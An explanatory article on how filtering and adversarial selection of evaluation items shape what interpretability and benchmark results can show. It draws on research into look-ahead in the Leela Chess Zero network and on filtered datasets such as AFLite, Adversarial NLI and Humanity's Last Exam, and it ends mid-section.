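# How the choice of test items shapes conclusions about model reasoning and interpretability

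## What a test set can show about how a model works

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down how the network gets from a question to an answer, so researchers have to infer it. They run the network on an evaluation set (a collection of questions, puzzles, positions or prompts) and either score its answers or examine its internal activity as it produces them. The items are seldom a representative sample of the inputs the network receives in use. People pick them because they are hard, have one clear answer, or were answered wrongly by another model. This selection limits which conclusions the results can support, and chess provides an unusually clear example.

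Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network, which takes one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. They ran it without the search program that normally surrounds it. In one of their puzzles, White can move a knight to g6, giving check to the black king in the corner on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The knight move is the only first move that wins, and Leela picks it.

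The model could have found the move in at least three ways. It might have worked through several continuations and chosen the one that ends in mate. It might have learned from many games to associate knight to g6 with this kind of position (king in the corner, escape square g8 covered, a rook or queen ready to reach the h-file). Or it might have learned only a crude preference for giving away a piece with check, which would favour the right move in many of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, even if the model ignored the rook. In 83% of those puzzles, compared with 47% in the collection they started from, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, largely because the first move so often gives a piece away.

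All three routes lead to g6, so the correct answer is not evidence for one over another. Changing the board helps a little to distinguish them. A commenter in the discussion thread *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* gave two variations on this puzzle. In one, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. In the other, a black knight on g2 guards h4. The sacrifice fails in both. The crude preference would still favour g6, so a network that declines the move must be using something more. It could be comparing continuations, or it could have learned the exception from enough failed attacks with a bishop on d2. The variations can distinguish these two explanations only if training never contained such a failure, which is hard to check for a network trained on an enormous number of games.

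### Search, look-ahead and their imitations

Search means generating several possible continuations, evaluating them and choosing one by comparison. Shannon (1950) illustrates this with a small example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a score, with higher scores better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1.

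Look-ahead is a weaker notion than search. A network looks ahead if it represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one, even if it considers only a single line of play. Jenner drew the distinction in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network that followed one promising line, found that it failed, and fell back on some safe move without comparing that move with anything would be using look-ahead but arguably not search. In the podcast episode *38.3*, Filan (2024) asked how the team had made the idea precise. Jenner answered that they would have liked to find a clear search tree but had to settle for a much broader idea, that the network represents moves it is likely to make soon and uses them to decide on a move now. Their experiments do not show whether it works back from a desirable checkmate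 or tries out candidate moves and examines the follow-ups. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same network handles more than one line.

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the current input to an answer without working through future steps, such as "put rooks on open files" in chess. Shannon listed several chess heuristics and said they had only "a kind of statistical validity", since one can probably find a counterexample to any chess principle.

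A multi-move pattern is a learned configuration that includes where pieces must be able to go later, and a network recognises it as a whole instead of computing it step by step. The knight-to-g6 pattern, with its exceptions for a bishop on d2 and a knight on g2, would be one. A network that relies on it has to carry information about h4, because the pattern only holds if the rook can get there. So finding information about a future square inside the network does not show whether the network is looking ahead or recognising a pattern. The commenter went further and argued that the methods Jenner and colleagues used could not distinguish the two even in principle.

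A shortcut is a simple regularity in an evaluation set that gives the right answer without the ability the set is meant to test. For example, if most winning moves in a set of chess puzzles are sacrifices, a network biased towards sacrifices will do better on that set but may do worse elsewhere. A set can contain a shortcut that the network doesn't use. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela's intermediate layers solve but its final output gets wrong, and 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice.

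Anything that plays decent chess is likely to combine search with pattern recognition. In the debate about Leela, the two extremes are a literal look-up table and a brute-force tree search with no heuristics. Shannon had already worked out why neither is practical. The table would need roughly 10^43 entries, and a complete search from the opening position would run through about 10^120 variations. He proposed searching a few moves deep, then scoring the resulting positions with a formula made of heuristics (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, and so on).

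Jenner made the same point in the thread with a hypothetical example. Suppose the training data contain a rook checkmate on h4 that a bishop blocks on h6. A network might learn only that case and fail when the rook is on h3. It might instead learn the pattern for the whole h-file, for rook checkmates anywhere, for checkmates by bishops too, or even for a rook that traps a queen. Each step is a bit less like memory and a bit more like an algorithm, and he guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The commenter replied that a sharp boundary didn't matter, because part of the range is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the observations in the paper. Both seem right. If so, it is more useful to ask how far a given mechanism generalizes to cases unlike those in training, which can be measured, than to ask whether a network uses pattern recognition or an algorithm.

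### Three ways of looking inside

A model's answers are not enough to establish how it works, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They mainly use three methods.

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the activations at one place in the network. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some small detail, such as a missing pawn. The researcher then runs the clean position again, but overwrites the activations at one place with those from the corrupted run before the computation continues. Leela suits this method because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can overwrite those for h4 in a single layer and leave the rest alone. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, that place held information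 that the network needed and that the corruption had changed. Researchers often state the drop in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a move with probability p; a drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. The result depends on the choice of both the clean position and the corrupted one. When Jenner's team took corruptions at random from their dataset, many parts of Leela seemed important, so the method did little to show where the important information was. They got clearer results from small changes that disrupted Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's.

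In ablation, researchers remove one component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and compare the output before and after. This needs a control, because almost any damage can make a network worse. Jenner told Filan that subtracting one direction from Leela's activations often spoiled its play, but that random changes had similarly large effects, so the first result meant little by itself. The choice of positions also matters, because if a simple heuristic already finds the right move, a researcher can disable a working look-ahead mechanism and see no change.

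A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given piece of information, such as the player's move after next, from the activations. If the probe is accurate on positions it was not trained on, the information can be read from the activations. As Cruz notes, this does not show that the network uses the information. A flexible enough probe may also compute some of the information itself, and the usual check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Probing also limits the choice of inputs, because each position needs a correct label. If the opponent has two good replies, there is no single future move to predict, so Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles in which the reply was fairly obvious. Their reported accuracy is for positions of that kind.

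Each method's result therefore applies to a network on a particular set of inputs, and a different set can give a different result. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the importance of one component of Leela varies between the groups. It matters more than any other component when the opponent captures on the square just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, but it plays a weaker role in the other three-move types. Research on language models has found the same problem with circuits, the groups of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually derive one circuit from a dataset for one task, which assumes that the model processes every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of a single task can share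 few connections and account poorly for each other's examples, and that a dataset which mixes mechanisms can yield one merged circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers had still largely not examined whether a circuit changes when the distribution of inputs changes but the model, task and method stay the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the separate question of whether a finding about one trained model carries over to another.

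### Which items for which claim

In a simple random sample, every member of a population has the same chance of being chosen, regardless of its features or how any model responds to it. The share of sampled items with some property therefore estimates the share in the population, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. A filtered set contains only the candidates that pass some rule, called the filter, so results on it describe the items that pass. Adding more items of the same kind makes that description more precise but doesn't make it a better description of the population.

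With about 22,500 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues had small error bars, but they cautioned that the bars cover only statistical error and that some unknown systematic error might be much larger. Their puzzles had been filtered in several ways. Lichess, the chess site that supplied them, generates puzzles from human games with software that selects interesting moments, so even a random sample of its puzzles would not be a random sample of chess positions. The team then discarded the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. The smaller network was the reference model, whose failures or successes decide which items stay, and Leela was the target model, which the conclusions are about.

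How much the choice of test items matters depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that a mechanism exists, meaning that the network uses it on some inputs. Almost any test set can support this, even one built to elicit the mechanism, provided the measurement on each item is sound. Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and say they do not claim look-ahead in every position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for its case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The researchers found an intermediate step for Texas, and when they swapped in the activity for California, the answer became Sacramento. A more direct route to the answer ran alongside, but these results are good evidence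 of two-step reasoning on that prompt. The researchers also say that their tools gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample.

To claim that a mechanism is common, researchers need a random sample of ordinary inputs, such as positions from actual games or prompts from actual users. Jenner acknowledged in a comment on his forum post that his team had studied only a very narrow subset of positions. They had used 2.5% of an already selective collection, and anecdotally the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Even with a random sample, researchers can count only how often their tool detects the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model had planned a rhyme word in advance in about half of the poems they investigated. They could not say whether the model didn't plan in the other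 half or their tool had missed it.

The most ambitious claim is that the mechanism explains the model's overall performance. Testing it again requires ordinary inputs, but researchers must also disable the mechanism and measure how far the score falls, which for chess means playing strength over whole games. How often the mechanism operates does not establish how much it contributes. Jenner's best guess, in the interview, was that some look-ahead always goes on in Leela but often has little influence because heuristics have already resolved the position. Sandmann and colleagues found positions in which look-ahead operated normally and the network still played a different move. Conversely, a mechanism that matters in only one position out of fifty could decide a good share of games if those positions tend to determine the result. Jenner pointed out that much of Leela's strength comes from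 very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. His team's puzzles cannot show how much look-ahead contributes to those decisions, because the team filtered out normal positions.

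## How selecting the items changes what follows from a result

A filter can make a rare mechanism look common. Suppose researchers begin with 1,000,000 chess positions, and a network needs look-ahead to find the best move in 2% of them (these numbers are invented). The researchers want difficult positions, so they apply a filter that keeps 30% of the 20,000 positions that need look-ahead and 0.5% of the other 980,000. This leaves 6,000 positions that need look-ahead and 4,900 that don't. The share that needs look-ahead has risen from 2% to 55%, although the network hasn't changed.

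Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write L for "the position needs look-ahead" and S for "the position passes the filter". Then

P(L given S) = P(S given L) × P(L) / P(S)

which here is 0.30 × 0.02 / 0.0109, or 0.55. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before filtering, the odds that a position needs look-ahead are 1 to 49. The filter is 60 times as likely to keep such a position as any other (30% against 0.5%), so the odds afterwards are 60 to 49. Only this ratio matters. A filter ten times as strict with both groups would leave a tenth as many positions and the same 55%.

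Someone who knows only the 55% has to divide its odds by that ratio to recover the original share, which is 2% if the ratio is 60, 17% if it is 6, and 55% if it is 1. Researchers seldom know the ratio, because calculating it requires knowing how many of the discarded positions need look-ahead, which is roughly what they wanted to find out.

### What the discarded items leave open

Economists have a standard way of handling this kind of ignorance. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes what follows from incomplete data if one assumes nothing about the missing part. The share of all positions that need look-ahead is a weighted average of the share among kept positions and the share among discarded ones:

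P(L) = P(L given S) × P(S) + P(L given not S) × P(not S)

The researchers can measure everything on the right except P(L given not S), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible value of P(L), and setting it to 1 gives the highest. The gap between the two is always P(not S), the share of items that the filter discarded. In the invented example, the bounds are 0.6% and 99.5%, a range that includes the true value of 2% but rules out very few others.

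Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 of the 900,000 chess puzzles described in the previous section, or 2.5%. If a finding were true of every kept puzzle, it would be true of at least 2.5% of the original collection and possibly all of it. If it were true of half the kept puzzles, it would be true of between 1.25% and 98.75% of the collection. Either way, the result leaves the other 97.5% of the puzzles undetermined, and it is even weaker evidence about chess positions that never became puzzles.

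If the team had put 9 million puzzles through the same filter and kept 225,000, their error bars would be about a third as wide, but these bounds would not change. Manski uses the term "identification problem" for a limit like this, which remains even with unlimited data.

The bounds also require an outcome with a limited range, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) states formally. They can therefore be used for a percentage of puzzles but not for an average drop in log odds. Log odds have no maximum, so a few extreme values among the discarded puzzles could in principle move the overall average anywhere.

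Bounds this wide can be criticized as useless. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran eventually said much the same about a cautious method he had helped to propose for surveys with missing answers. The usual remedy is to assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. It is even harder to defend when researchers designed the filter to select positions likely to need look-ahead, because the assumption would hold only if the filter had failed to do that.

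A more plausible assumption is that look-ahead is no more common among discarded positions than among kept ones. In the invented example, this lowers the upper bound from 99.5% to 55%. But if a finding holds in every kept puzzle, the upper bound stays at 100%. A better response is to test a random sample of the discarded puzzles, which researchers still have after filtering a collection. Survey researchers often lack this option because they can't recover the answers of people who refused to reply.

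### When a filter makes a correct answer stronger evidence

The argument so far concerns how common a mechanism is. For the question of what produced one particular correct answer, filtering can help.

Suppose a network finds the winning move in a puzzle. Either it took the later moves into account somehow, or it used a crude heuristic. Assume that a network that takes the later moves into account always plays the right move. If the heuristic would succeed half the time, a correct answer is twice as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it favours the first by 2 to 1. If the heuristic would succeed only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20 to 1.

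These ratios multiply the prior odds. If the prior probability that the network sees the tactic is 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The 2-to-1 evidence raises them to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%, and the 20-to-1 evidence raises them to 20 to 4, or 83%. Counting also gives 83%. Of 1,000 hard puzzles, the network sees the tactic in 200 and guesses in the other 800, and 40 of the guesses succeed. It gets 240 puzzles right, and it saw the tactic in 200 of those.

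One way to make lucky guesses rare is to discard the items that a weak reference model solves. In the chess study, the small reference network gave the right move a probability of at most 10% in every puzzle that was kept. If Leela's guesses were no better than that, a correct answer would favour the explanation that Leela saw the tactic over the explanation that it guessed by at least 10 to 1. The probability that Leela saw the tactic would then rise from the same 20% prior to at least 71%.

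The filter makes guessing much less likely, but a correct answer still isn't enough to distinguish look-ahead from a multi-move pattern. If the 20% prior is split evenly between those two, leaving 80% for a guess that succeeds 5% of the time, then after a correct answer the probabilities are about 42% for look-ahead, 42% for a multi-move pattern and 17% for a guess.

Even the rise to 83% holds only if the target model guesses like the reference model and the filter leaves the prior unchanged.

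#### Whether the target model guesses like the reference model

A filter removes the items that the reference model's heuristics get right, but the target model may have other heuristics. Suppose the reference network has no bias toward sacrifices, so many puzzles with sacrifices pass the filter, and the target network has a crude bias toward them that finds the right move in 40% of the kept puzzles. A correct answer is then only 2.5 times as likely if the target saw the tactic as if it guessed, so the probability that it saw the tactic rises from the 20% prior to 38%. If the two models' guesses were entirely unrelated, the filter would not strengthen the inference, because the target's guesses would succeed as often on the kept puzzles as on the whole collection. The filter helps only to the extent that both models tend to guess wrong on the same items.

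Language models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more agreement between models that are individually accurate and between models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets with one model at a time. Consistent with the first study, filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filtering model. The assumption is therefore safest for closely related models. Leela and its reference network are not especially close, since Leela is a transformer with 109 million parameters and the reference is a convolutional network with 390,000.

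*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how far two models' errors overlap on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each model answers each question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question. Suppose that on one question the first model gives the wrong answer B four times and the right answer once, while the second gives B twice and the right answer three times. Both models give the same wrong answer in 8 pairs and the right answer in 3. The other 22 pairs, including those 8, contain at least one wrong answer, so the measure is 8/22, or 36%. The full measure adds up these counts over all the questions. It can't distinguish a bad guess from faulty reasoning, so it is only a rough guide to whether two models guess alike.

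#### Whether the filter changes the prior

The tactic may be hardest to detect in the puzzles on which heuristics fail. Suppose that the network detects the tactic in 20% of all puzzles but only 1% of the filtered ones. With a prior of 1%, the 20-to-1 evidence gives odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, which is lower than the 33% without the filter. In this example, the filter helps only if the prior stays above about 2.4%. The prior could also rise if the filter mainly removes puzzles that have no tactic to detect.

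The network's success rate helps estimate how often it found the tactic rather than guessed. If it solves a share c of the puzzles that the reference model failed, and guesses succeed at rate g, then it found the tactic in a share (c − g)/(1 − g) of them. With g at 5%, a success rate of 24% implies that it found the tactic in 20% of the puzzles, and a success rate of 6% implies about 1%. The calculation needs the success rate on all the puzzles the reference model failed, but Jenner and colleagues also discarded those that Leela got wrong, so its success rate on the final set is 100% by construction. The estimate will also be wrong if the official answers are wrong, and label errors tend to be concentrated among the items that models fail.

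### Items that pass the filter through bad luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question wrong on one run and right on the next. A filter that keeps the questions a model got wrong on a single run will therefore keep some that the model normally answers correctly.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 easier questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of 500 harder ones. On one run, it will fail about 50 of the easier questions and 350 of the harder ones. Researchers keep only these 400 questions, so the model's score on them from that run is 0%. When they run the same model on them again, it answers about 45 of the easier questions and 105 of the harder ones correctly, scoring about 37.5% even though it hasn't improved. A new model with the same abilities would also score about 37.5%, and researchers who compared this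 with 0% might credit the new model with a mechanism that the old one lacked.

This is regression to the mean. When two measurements are imperfectly correlated, items that are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an exceptionally high midterm score, who will on average do less exceptionally on the final without having become any less able. In the invented case, a stricter filter removes most of the luck. If researchers keep only questions that the model fails three times running, about 172 remain, almost all of them from the harder group. The model still answers about 30% of these correctly on the fourth run, which is its real success rate on the harder questions.

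Leela's policy network always gives the same output for the same position, but chance in training still affects which positions it fails on. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, would probably fail on a somewhat different set, so it would look better than the first network on the positions the first one failed.

Psychologists have made inferences from selected items for over a century. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) criticizes studies that select people or trials showing no awareness of a stimulus on one test, find that the stimulus still affects performance on another, and conclude that an unconscious process is responsible. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. Shanks describes it with the formula z(X) = r × z(Y), where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean and r is the correlation between the two tests. He simulated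 200 participants with a correlation of 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, so the formula predicts that they will be only 0.36 standard deviations below average on performance. Participants who scored zero or less for awareness had an average performance score of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group, where a score of zero meant the stimulus had no effect. They seem to perform well without awareness, although the simulation included no unconscious process.

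Shanks also notes that models with one underlying variable can reproduce this pattern, so it is not evidence for two separate processes. The same objection applies when a weak network fails a puzzle and a strong one solves it. The strong network may have a mechanism that the weak one lacks, or it may have more of the same ability.

The effect can be large. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers. An earlier team built a replacement test set, ImageNet-v2, and found that accuracy on it was 11.7 percentage points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noisy selection. The earlier team had tried to match the two sets by asking about ten people per photograph whether the label was right, then choosing new photographs with approval rates similar to those of the old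 ones. But the new candidates probably fitted their labels less well overall, so a high approval rate was more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an old one. In the original measurements, the new photographs averaged 73% approval and the old ones 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh judgements per photograph, the new ones averaged 80.7% and the old ones 85.2%. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

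They compare the problem to a pile of fair coins. If the pile is large enough and each coin is flipped ten times, some will land heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish them from two-headed coins, but another ten would. Similarly, an evaluation set needs one run to select the items and a separate run to score the reference model on them. The error goes in the opposite direction when researchers select successes. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently too high when a tuning procedure chose a language model's best-scoring configuration and then reported that same score.

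### Correlations that the filter creates

A filter can also create a relationship between two things that were unrelated. Suppose that two models each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and that their successes are independent. Both will be right on 360 questions, both will be wrong on 160, and each will be the only one right on another 240. Researchers suspect that questions neither model can answer are faulty, so they drop those 160. In the full set, the second model was right 60% of the time whether or not the first model was. In the remaining 840, it is still right on 60% of the questions the first model gets right, but on 100% of those the first model gets wrong. The filter alone makes the models seem to have complementary strengths, perhaps even different mechanisms.

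Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Here the collider is whether a question stays in the set, which depends on both models' results. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people for academic ability, sporting ability or both. Among its students the two abilities are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among the applicants. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* covers analyses restricted to one value of a yes-or-no collider, such as an analysis of only the questions that pass a filter. It mentions the "obesity paradox" as a possible medical case. Obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among older or chronically ill people, but it goes with higher mortality in the general population.

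Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially affect associations. They note that researchers readily accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but often assume it has little effect on associations. The effect on associations matters for any study that compares groups of items within a filtered set, such as chess puzzles with and without a sacrifice.

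Suppose that out of 10,000 positions, 10% have a winning sacrifice and 10% have a long forced line, independently of each other. If the reference network fails exactly when at least one of these features is present, the filter keeps 1,900 positions. In this filtered set, 10% of the positions with a sacrifice also have a long line, compared with all of the positions without a sacrifice, because the filter removes positions that have neither feature. A researcher who saw only the filtered set would conclude that sacrifices and long lines tend to exclude each other.

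The size of the distortion depends on how the two features combine to affect a position's chance of being kept. Suppose instead that the filter keeps 1% of positions with neither feature, 3% of those with one and 9% of those with both. Then 25% of the kept positions have a long line, whether or not they have a sacrifice. The filter has still raised the share with a long line from 10% to 25%, but the comparison between the groups is correct. Researchers usually can't tell from the filtered set alone which case applies.

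### Whether to select hard items at all

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, grant that adversarial filtering can remove items that are easy only because of a trivial shortcut, and that hard test sets can be smaller. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% typically takes a few thousand items. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, takes roughly a hundred times as many. Filtering also reduces the number of items needed to study a mechanism. In the invented example at the start of this section, about two of 100 random positions would need look-ahead, compared with about 55 of 100 filtered ones, so a researcher studying how look-ahead works would sensibly start with the filtered positions.

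Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting the items that a reference model fails is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. This filter can remove every item that tests a required skill because the reference model has already mastered it. It also favors models whose mistakes differ from the reference model's. Suppose that the reference model and a new model each fail 200 of 1,000 items, with no overlap. The new model scores 100% on the reference model's 200 failures and looks much better, though both models are right on 80% of the full set.

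That example is deliberately extreme. Phang and colleagues found that filtering items with a strong model lowered scores for nearly every model they tried, including unrelated ones. Much of the difficulty is therefore shared across models. But the ranking of the models changed depending on which model was used for filtering.

Removing the puzzles that a small network can solve leaves a test set that no longer covers the skills that network has mastered. This matters more for research on mechanisms than for benchmarks, because the puzzles Jenner discarded include those that Leela may solve with heuristics the small network has also learned. Filtering also gives developers an incentive to build models that differ from the one used as the filter, but that matters less here because nobody is competing for a high score on Jenner's puzzles.

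## Benchmarks built from questions that models get wrong

Researchers began to build tests out of model failures because models were getting high scores on existing tests for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI, a collection of more than half a million such pairs, was a standard test. By 2020, a language model called RoBERTa classified 92.6% of its held-out pairs correctly. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) also trained RoBERTa on the second sentences alone. It still got 72% right, compared with about a third for guessing. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both, so this version must have used shortcuts, such as associations between particular words and answers.

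### Filtering out shortcuts

Le Bras and colleagues studied AFLite, a procedure that an earlier team had introduced to remove items that models can answer through a shortcut, without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. AFLite first trains a model on a small random part of the data (10% for SNLI) and sets that part aside. The trained model turns every remaining item into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits these items at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and using it to predict the answers in the other. Each item's predictability score is the share of its predictions that were correct. If the classifiers got an item right in 58 of the 60 splits that tested it, its score is 97%. AFLite discards the highest-scoring items above a set threshold, up to a fixed number, then repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest. It stops when too few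 items pass the threshold or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues' strictest filtering cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. On the filtered data, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and the accuracy of a version given only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72% to 48.5%. RoBERTa scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 pairs chosen at random, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Filtering in repeated rounds also contributed to the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the same number of pairs was removed in a single round with a single model.

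AFLite probably did remove some pairs that models could solve with a shortcut. HANS is a separate test that includes pairs in which the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but doesn't follow from it. RoBERTa got 28.2% of these right after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on the third that AFLite kept, and 19.6% after training on a random third. The filtering made little difference on several other tests. AFLite also can't distinguish pairs that are easy because of a shortcut from pairs that are simply easy, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard some of the simply easy ones. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the pairs that remained.

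Other teams asked people to write the hard items. For Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers wrote sentence pairs while a model classified each one in real time, and they had an incentive to make it fail. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two, and the training data for later rounds included items written in earlier ones. AdversarialQA used the same method for reading-comprehension questions, with three different models. This method selects more strongly against the model than filtering a fixed collection does, because a writer can keep revising an item until the model gets it wrong.

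### How the reference model changes the ranking

Phang and colleagues measured how the choice of reference model affects a test. They took four datasets, two for natural language inference and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and adapted AFLite to filter the evaluation items without training on them. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the reference model, then evaluated all 18 on every resulting test.

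On MultiNLI, a relative of SNLI that covers many genres of text, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. With one of the strongest models as the reference model for filtering, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of reference model, in no consistent way. The filter may penalize models that make the same mistakes as the reference model. Alternatively, the remaining items may be so hard that every model is close to guessing. Much of the ranking would then be due to chance, and a larger test would help.

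Both seem to play a part. On the multiple-choice datasets, most models still scored well above chance, and the better ones still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. This suggests that much of the disorder on MultiNLI was noise. But noise doesn't explain why nearly every model ranked several places lower on a test filtered by its own pretrained version than on the unfiltered test, and why none ranked higher.

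Adversarial NLI is a more extreme example. Phang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ordinary inference data and tested it on the two rounds of items that people had written to make RoBERTa answer wrongly. It scored markedly below chance. A model that knew nothing about language would have scored at chance, so RoBERTa's score reflects how the writers chose the items rather than its ability to draw inferences. The largest models in the study beat chance on these rounds, which is some evidence of better inference, but their lead over RoBERTa exaggerates how much better they are.

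### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam applies the same idea to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers screened submissions against the best models of the time to find questions those models could not answer. After release, they also checked by hand any question that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, and removed those with answers that were easy to find online (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

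When the benchmark came out in January 2025, leading models scored below 10%. The screening had largely guaranteed this by removing questions that the reference models answered correctly. Suppose specialists submit 10,000 questions and the reference models can answer 70% of them. The organisers keep the other 3,000, on which the reference models score zero. If the reference models could answer only 10%, the organisers would keep 9,000, and the score would still be zero. So a reference model's launch score is almost useless for judging how well it answers expert questions in general. Even the few points above zero can come from lucky guesses and from questions that the model happened to miss during screening.

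A milder filter also limits scores in advance. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents mathematics questions from a workshop where contributors could keep a question only if at most three of five models solved it. The five models' average score on the screening run therefore could not exceed 60%, however good they were.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen a lot. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, early 2026) tested several models on the exam's text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 24.9%. Developers have released stronger models since. Newer models evidently give the official answer to many questions that older ones missed. But part of the rise may not be progress, because newer models may just have different weaknesses from the reference models used to screen the questions. It is safer to compare two later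 models that played no part in the screening.

The rise in scores also doesn't show how the newer models find their answers. A model might know the hummingbird's anatomy from a paper in its training data or work out the number from more general knowledge, and it would get the same mark either way. Some of the remaining failures may not be the models' errors, because the official answers are sometimes wrong.

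### How label errors collect among failures

Suppose that a share e of the items in a test have label errors, that a model fails a share f of those items, and that it answers a share a of the sound items correctly. Failures on mislabelled items then make up e × f of the whole test, and failures on sound items make up (1 − e) × (1 − a). The share of the model's failures that fall on mislabelled items is

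share = e f / (e f + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 3% are mislabelled (e), and a model fails 95% of those (f). It then fails 28.5 of the 30 mislabelled items on average. If its accuracy on the 970 sound items is 90%, it fails 97 of them, and label errors account for 23% of its failures. If its accuracy is 97%, it fails only about 29 sound items, and label errors account for 49%. The share rises because the more accurate model fails fewer sound items but just as many mislabelled ones.

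The result also depends heavily on f. A model can match a wrong official answer, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The value of e is 3% throughout the table.

| Failure rate on mislabelled items (f) | Accuracy on sound items 50% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 23% | 49% | 75% |
| 50% | 3% | 13% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% | 38% |

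Phang and colleagues had found an early sign of the problem in their two inference datasets, where five people had labelled each item. Labellers agreed less often on the items that survived filtering with stronger reference models, while agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite discarded in its first round. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the data were not enough to tell which.

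### A direct test with relabelled photographs

Testing the formula properly requires a large set of items whose labels people have checked, regardless of whether models get those items wrong. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs now meet this condition because a recent project relabelled all of them from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used 103 public image classifiers to filter these photographs in hundreds of ways and counted the wrong labels among those that remained.

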